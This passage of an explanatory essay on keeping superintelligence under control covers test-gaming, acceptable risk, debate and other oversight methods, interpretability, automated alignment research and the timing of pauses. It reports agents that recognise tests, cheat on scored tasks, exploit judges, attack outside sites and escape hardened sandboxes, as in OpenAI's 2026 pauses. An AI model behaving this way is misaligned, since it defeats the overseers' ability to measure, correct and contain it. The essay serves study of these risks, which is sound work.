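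The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when tested. Suppose M would attempt a breach on 1 real task in 100, but recognises 999 of every 1,000 trials as tests and behaves well in those. In testing it would fail only once in 100,000 tasks, so it would have a 97% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The company would calculate an upper bound of 0.1% when the true rate was 1%. Even three million trials would produce only about 30 failures and an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which would be precise but a thousand times too low.

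There is already evidence for this possibility. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reasoning about how they would be scored, and in its September guidelines, OpenAI tells training teams to track "meta-gaming", in which a model detects a test and adjusts its behaviour. Bilge, who works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues that testing can show that a model has a capability or goal, but never that it lacks one. This claim is probably too strong for capabilities, because a model that still fails a task after thorough training on it is probably unable to do it. It is much closer to the truth for goals, since a model with bad goals may have a reason to hide them.

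OpenAI partly addresses this by replaying records of real coding sessions, which should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary work. It also monitors its frontier models in all internal use, so every real task provides some evidence. Gathering evidence this way works for failures that a company can detect and reverse, but not for one that would end its control over the model. Testing can also be dangerous, because the tester has to run the agent and give it some access to a computer. The developer therefore needs an argument for safety before running the tests that are supposed to provide evidence of it.

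### How much risk is acceptable?

Safety rules in other industries usually include a number for acceptable risk. American nuclear regulators have a goal for how often a reactor's core is damaged, and aviation regulators limit the probability of failures that could destroy an airliner. For AI, Buhl and colleagues include a sample limit in their sketch of a safety case, and Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment, but neither group recommends its figure. The estimate in the last row is Geoffrey Hinton's. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number".

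| Event | Limit or estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure that could destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Damage to a nuclear reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| AI causes 1,000 or more deaths (Buhl and colleagues' sample limit) | 1 in 10 million per year |
| AI causes a catastrophe (Clymer and colleagues' example) | 1 in 1,000 per deployment |
| AI wipes out humanity (Hinton's estimate) | About 1 in 190 per year |

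Hinton's estimate is about 50,000 times the example limit that Buhl and colleagues use, and it is for a far worse outcome. The two numbers differ in kind, since the limit is a standard for a single system and the estimate is a personal judgement about the whole world. Hinton has also put the risk above 50%, which shows how imprecise such judgements are. But that uncertainty is not reassuring. An aircraft maker would not get permission to carry passengers if its engineers disagreed about whether a new model had a 10% or a 50% chance of crashing.

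Aviation regulators accept built-in backups and separate tests of each part instead of three billion hours of flight, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in a given hour is one in a billion. OpenAI's layers of defence (alignment, containment, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring) rely on similar reasoning. If the four layers failed independently and each let through 1 dangerous act in 100, only 1 in 100 million would get past them all. However, a very capable model might find one method that defeats every layer. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the overall risk would also be about 1 in 1,000, and improving any single layer would hardly reduce it.

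Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. A 1 in 10 million annual chance of 1,000 deaths averages 0.0001 deaths a year. Applied literally to the death of all eight billion people, the same average would require a limit of about 1 in 80 trillion per year, which nobody could demonstrate for any new technology. Regulators might reasonably accept more risk in exchange for large benefits, but most of the people exposed to the danger would have had no part in that decision.

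Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2025 that companies should calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they release it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance that the bomb would destroy the earth had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at about 90%.

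The atomic bomb's designers could work out how much energy a runaway reaction would need and how quickly it would lose heat. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later insisted that they had found such a reaction impossible, not just unlikely. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so a Compton constant would rest on the same guesses as the survey answers. Publishing the calculation could still be useful, because outsiders could see and challenge the assumptions a company needed to get the figure down to, say, 1%.

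Developers cannot yet support the top claim of such a safety case. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano, who was speaking as a private citizen, hopes AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. A developer following that plan would have to start building superintelligence before it had the evidence a safety case requires.

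## Can people check a system more capable than they are?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. If all of a superintelligence's work were like this, people could supervise it without matching its ability. Mathematics comes closest, but even mathematical work is harder to check than it looks.

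### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

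About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a program does this, because there are too many steps for a person. The check requires no mathematical insight and doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever wrote the proof.

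People still have to check what the proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would make a proof impossible, but a different one could make a hard theorem trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

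Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Definitions can also be very long. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, relies on around 5,600 lines of them. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it.

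Mathematicians can deal with these problems because reading a statement is usually far less work than finding a proof, and a definition doesn't change while people check it for errors.

### Advice without an answer key

Most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence have no such checker. Suppose a government asks one how to reform its pension system. The results will take decades to appear, and nobody will see what a different reform would have done. A good answer also depends on how much voters value fairness between generations, which no program can look up.

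Tests can check software only in part, because they cover only what someone thought to write down. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) points out that correct code also has to be consistent with decisions that appear nowhere in it, such as a team's decision to reject an approach it had tried.

Faulty changes can also get through because an agent works faster than people can review, even if it is no cleverer than they are. In Gholinejad's simple model, reviewers can read a fixed number of changes a day. Suppose they can read 100, and they catch 80% of the faulty ones they read. If an agent makes 100 changes a day and 5% are faulty, the reviewers catch four of the five faulty changes and one gets through. If it makes 1,000, there are 50 faulty changes, but the reviewers still catch only four, and 46 get through.

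### Debate, critics and weak teachers

Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. The best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right.

Suppose a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. Checking everything would mean examining a million claims at the lowest level. In a debate, the opponent disputes one sub-claim at each level, and the judge ignores the rest. After six steps, the judge has one simple claim to check. In the first debate experiment, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59% with random pixels and 89% when two debaters chose them.

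Debate works only if the opponent can find the false sub-claim. A dishonest debater might construct an argument so long and tangled that neither side can say where it goes wrong. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this danger, but experiments have mostly tested simpler ones.

Those experiments have given mixed results. By 2024, several had found that debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but it helped less when the judge could see everything. The second situation is closer to supervising a superintelligence, because people might have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

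In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single AI adviser made no significant difference. The accuracy of weighted group votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Debate mostly served to undo false beliefs, and individual judges were still wrong about 42% of the time.

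AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters because developers can't afford to pay people to judge millions of training examples.

A second method is to have one model criticise another's work. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that much of the value of debate comes from criticism. In its tests on code and logic puzzles, a single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate. The critique helped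 in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic that knows no more than the judge would have little to add.

The weakest judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones. However, the two models might agree on something false, and the judge would then hear no objection.

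Developers would use these methods mainly to train models, which is a much harder test of a judge than a single question because training rewards the model for exploiting any blind spot. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using scores from a weaker judge model. Without a critic, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the training used the correct answers.

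The stability matters more than the gain of two percentage points. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They noticed the problem in mathematics, where they could look up the answers, but a similar bias might be much harder to spot in advice about pensions.

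The third method is to train a strong model on a weaker judge's labels and hope that it learns the task without copying the mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples for GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model did almost as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

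PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment needs. A more fundamental worry is that a superintelligence could probably predict human mistakes very well, whereas a small model's mistakes may look like noise to a large one. The superintelligence might learn to say what its overseers would believe, which would score as well as the truth wherever they can't tell the difference.

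### What a 400-point gap means

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two numbers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the same idea to oversight. In each of four games, an overseer (the "Guard") tries to stop an opponent (the "Houdini") from getting away with something. If their ratings in the game are G and H, the overseer's chance of winning is

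p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When H is 400 points above G, p is 1/11, or about 9%, which means odds of ten to one against the overseer.

Engels and colleagues gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. A 400-point gap in general ratings means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker model's. The overseer's odds of losing a particular game may differ from ten to one, because general ability may help one role more than the other. The table shows how often oversight would succeed at that gap, estimated from their fitted curves.

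| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate clearly has the highest success rate, but that rate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random.

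These rates already account for the overseer getting help. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 41% of the time. That may still be better than one very large step.

The effect of greater ability was more encouraging in debate than in the code game. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the code game, attackers gained more from greater ability than defenders did, mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because they hid them better.

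The success rates are not a forecast for a real superintelligence, because the games were simple and the researchers told the models to misbehave. But Engels and colleagues, who include Max Tegmark, also point out that the risk of losing control accumulates over generations of AI, whatever the exact figures are. If each new generation brings an independent 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after n generations is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below half at the seventh. With a new generation every six months, that would take three and a half years. Better oversight methods or less frequent generations would lengthen this period.

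### Looking inside the model

Another approach, called interpretability, is to study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers, rather than judging only the answers. Researchers have made progress in understanding individual mechanisms. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Only the internal evidence showed that this explanation was wrong. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

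There is also some evidence that people can detect a model's hidden aims. Anthropic's researchers found in 2024 that a simple classifier trained on internal activity could predict almost perfectly when one of the company's "sleeper agents" was about to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams also had the training data, so interpretability only partly explains their success.

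In both cases, researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew there was something to find. Aims that nobody planted might be harder to recognise. A classifier needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and nobody can label examples of an aim they haven't thought of. An aim may also be spread across many small tendencies that together lead to trouble only in a situation the model has not yet met. Interpretability can therefore provide evidence that a model has a particular aim, but like testing, it can't yet show that a bad one is absent. Training away whatever the tool detects may also leave the aim in place in a form the tool misses.

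### Letting AI do alignment research

If people can't solve these problems in time, perhaps AI can. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, but the plan continued without them. Its four steps are to build a model that can do useful alignment research but is not yet too dangerous to supervise, check it as well as possible, run many copies, and use what they discover to align the next model.

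Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of part of this plan. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Two human researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 after a week on the problem. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, the Claude agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on coding (0.47). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

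The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to always choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. Anthropic could catch and disqualify these attempts because the agents' task was unusually easy to score. Anthropic warns that later models may produce an "alien science" whose ideas people can't verify.

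In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix ten faults in smaller models, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For deception, its methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for those of six experienced researchers. But the difference between Claude's best method and the best human proposal was much smaller. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

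A further experiment is more relevant to superintelligence, because the supervisor was weaker than the model it had to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working to fix a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, both figures come from tests of known faults, and some faults may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

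The main objection to the plan is that people would have to trust the AI's research before they could verify it. Suppose a model proposes a new training method to make its successor honest. If people can check whether the method would work, they need the model only to save time, but if they can't, they have to trust the model, and the research was supposed to find out whether such models are trustworthy. A dishonest model could do excellent work on everything people can measure and still leave a flaw in something they can't measure.

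Leike has argued that evaluating research is generally easier than doing it, just as checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one. This is plausible for experiments with a clear score, but less so for deciding which experiments would show that a superintelligence is safe, where researchers still disagree about each other's work after years of argument. METR's finding that models design poor evaluations suggests that AI is currently weakest at the part of research that people find hardest to check.

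A partial solution is to use AI for alignment research only where people can test the results, and to have other models check for cheating. In the follow-up, a monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because such attempts still tend to show up in the model's written reasoning. That may not last, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

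*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes relying less on trust by accepting a model's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. If that limit is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten of them. But nobody has checks with a known limit for a claim like "this successor will be honest."

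### Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

Two proposals try to avoid having to trust a powerful agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to build a system that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues call it "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions, so it should have no reason to resist being switched off.

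Such a system could also act as a guardrail for an agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true), summed over all the theories

Suppose there are two theories. The first is 90% likely to be true and gives a 0.01% chance of harm, and the second is 10% likely and gives a 20% chance. Weighted by those likelihoods, the overall chance of harm is about 2%. If the limit were 1%, the guardrail would block the action, whereas a system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

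Guaranteed safe AI applies the standard of mathematical proof to behaviour in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a chance of failure below one in a million. The AI could do the harder task of finding the proof, and a simple program could check it, as Lean does for mathematical proofs.

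This seems feasible for a system that controls an electricity grid. Engineers have good models of generators and power lines, and an acceptable outcome might be that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Harm to people is much harder to specify. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies only to a model, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove, for example, that a given DNA sequence could never hurt anyone. The zero in Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a specification goes wrong even when it is one line long and every term has an exact meaning. A specification of harm would have to cover injury, deception, lost freedom and damage that appears decades later, and a very capable system would be good at finding whatever the specification left out.

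Supporters reply that partial guarantees are still useful, and that AI could help people write much better models of the world. Using the method only for narrow tasks would also avoid the need to specify harm in general. This defence is reasonable, but advising on pensions and automating research are not narrow tasks, and developers want superintelligence for such work.

Scientist AI is more flexible, because it could answer questions in ordinary language about almost anything. But it offers an estimate instead of a proof, and the estimate depends on whether the true theory is among those it considers. It might also not stay harmless in use, because anyone could ask it which steps would achieve some goal and then carry them out. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn such tools into agents, because agents are more useful and can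 learn faster by choosing their own experiments.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers this, since people could use agents and still restrain them. But an agent might search for actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as the models in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to exploit their judge. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000. An agent that submitted harmful plans at random would almost always be blocked. But if it could predict the guardrail's verdicts, it could go through a million harmful plans before submitting any and find about ten that would pass.

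## What would be gained and lost by waiting?

Nobody yet has a dependable way to check a superintelligence, and finding one could take years. But people whom the technology might have saved would die in the meantime. How long a delay is justified depends on how fast the danger falls and on whose lives count.

### The break-even point

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths when it worked and kill everyone when it didn't, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of universal death by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

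The exact figure is slightly lower. Let m be the share of people who die in a year, P the chance of catastrophe if someone launches the system now, and Q the chance if they launch it a year later. A person's chance of survival is 1 − P without the delay and (1 − m)(1 − Q) with it, so waiting is better when

P − Q > m(1 − Q)

If P is 10%, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.63 percentage points. If P is 50%, a cut of 0.35 points is enough, because each person who died during the wait would have had a 50% chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway.

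The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Only people now alive count, and they count equally, whatever their age.
- Survival is all that matters, not how long or how well people live afterwards.
- A superintelligence that works prevents every death, and one that fails kills everybody.
- Someone will build it in either case, and the delay lasts exactly a year.
- Nothing else changes during that year. No war or pandemic breaks out, and no rival launches first.

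If a working superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would cause half as many additional deaths, and the break-even point would fall to about 0.35 points. If a failed one killed half of humanity instead of all of it, the break-even point would double to about 1.4. Even if the cures always took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would still postpone them by a year.

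The average also hides a conflict between age groups. In developed countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so on these assumptions they would benefit from a one-year delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year would need a cut of nearly ten percentage points to benefit.

### Why Bostrom reached two answers

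The first assumption matters most. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who could ever live. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and supposed each could support ten billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he held that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

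His 2026 paper counts only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching at once beats never launching, in expected years of life, when

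(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk as high as the cut-off. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and the formula compares launching now only with never launching.

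The two papers are consistent. *Astronomical Waste* already argued that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety. Someone who also values future generations has far more to lose from extinction, and nearly all those generations could still exist after a delay.

The ten million years are a misleading guide to how long humanity should wait, because other dangers accumulate in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence. Suppose war, engineered diseases and other hazards together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove it. Ten years of waiting would then cancel out a one-percentage-point gain in AI safety. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity,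 and warned that selfish developers would accept higher risks.

### How long, and when?

The best length of delay depends on how fast the risk falls. The table applies the break-even calculation year after year, starting from a 20% risk and keeping the death rate at 0.7%.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 11 years | 6% |
| 50% | 4 years | 1% |
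| 90% | Under 2 years | 0.3% |

Waiting achieves too little if safety research barely progresses, and it soon becomes unnecessary if research progresses very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and in most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Caring less about the distant future or being averse to risk usually lengthens the best delay. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time left.

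His figures probably understate how long people now alive should wait. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, more than three times the present death rate. The true rate for this group starts low and climbs as its members age. With his rate, the best wait in the table's second row falls from 11 years to less than one.

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He assumes that this produces very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year, followed by diminishing returns. The best plan in many of his scenarios is therefore to pause for between a few months and a few years, just after developers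 have AGI but before they deploy it widely. In some scenarios it is also better to reach AGI sooner. He calls moving quickly to AGI and then slowly to wide deployment "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This plan requires a developer to hold back a finished and immensely valuable system when rivals are probably close behind. The developer also has to keep it contained, because a system can do harm before any launch, as in the Hugging Face attack. Bostrom assumes the early burst of safety progress but doesn't show that it would happen. If researchers can't tell whether the system is deceiving them, access to it may help much less than he supposes.

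In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic expected people to quote the paper's surgery comparison in support of acceleration and forget the qualifications. Bostrom replied, in the discussion of the paper, that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might be one component of a better view. The paper makes no policy recommendation.

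### What would the extra time be for?

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a serious way. He writes that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Bostrom points out that a premature pause can also do lasting damage if people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

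Amodei believes the situation has changed because current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He wants to slow progress rather than halt it, because he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

By the break-even calculation, the proposed two-year delay would only have to lower a 10% risk to about 8.7%. Amodei's prediction is much stronger, and it depends on how much researchers achieve in the extra time, which may be too little. Suppose that alignment needs six more years of work at today's rate and that critical capabilities are two years away. Two extra years would leave a third of the work undone. If developers moved enough staff and chips to alignment to double the rate during those extra years, they would just finish. Nobody knows whether the real figure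 is six years or sixty, or whether doubling the resources would come close to doubling the rate.

Slowing AI could also slow the safety research that relies on it. A developer that kept its best models switched off would lose the help of automated researchers like Anthropic's. But the disappointing result those researchers got in Anthropic's real training system shows that more AI labour does not guarantee faster progress on safety.

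### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI provided the first real cases of waiting in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes that summer's pause as the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes which work the company stopped after the attack. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run and a significant amount of other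 work were still on hold at publication, but smaller training runs continued.

Meanwhile, engineers isolated model-written code more strictly, removed shared services that agents might exploit and extended monitoring to more kinds of training. They moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which suggests that the halt had interrupted that research too.

The second pause came about a month later, after an agent found the gap in OpenAI's DNS settings on 20 September. The company stopped that run and suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the company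 also decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training.

OpenAI says this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported later that month that the company had resumed training with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. They also found a flaw in widely used software outside the company.

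The company has not published a figure for what the pauses cost. In August it described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said that pausing had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

The two halts lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had delayed superintelligence by that long, they would have needed to cut risk by only about 0.05 percentage points to break even, and repairing several escape routes could plausibly achieve that. But the time went mostly on containment and monitoring, which are easier to improve in two weeks than alignment, and the August work still left the gap that the agent found in September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

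### Stockpiled chips

A long pause could end in a sudden jump if large training runs stop while chip production and algorithm research continue. Developers would build up a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that they could use all at once when the pause ends. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, two years of better chips and higher spending would allow a training run about 14 times as large. With better algorithms as well, effective compute would be about 127 times as great.

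Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point at about the same time, but in steps, learning from weaker systems along the way. The danger therefore comes from how a pause ends, and developers could limit it by increasing the size of their runs gradually. A pause would also make new data centres less profitable, so companies might buy chips more slowly. The effect of a halt as short as OpenAI's is small, because effective compute grows by less than a fifth in 25 days.

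Bostrom raises a worse possibility, that a pause could last until a superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody would be able to govern it.

### Less careful rivals

A company that pauses alone may simply hand the lead to a competitor. When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After incidents of its own, Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training, 北京商报 reported. Governments are also tempted to keep going. In September, Trump refused to slow AI down, telling reporters that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead.

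How much this matters depends on how careless the rival is. Suppose a leading developer's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a year's pause would reduce it to 7%, and a rival's system would carry a 30% risk. Leaving ordinary deaths aside, the pause makes the world safer only if it gives the rival less than about a 13% chance of launching first. A coordinated limit would avoid much of this problem if others kept to it. Bostrom warns that an agreement might drive work into secret programmes or, if it exempted national security, into the armed forces.

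### Benefits postponed

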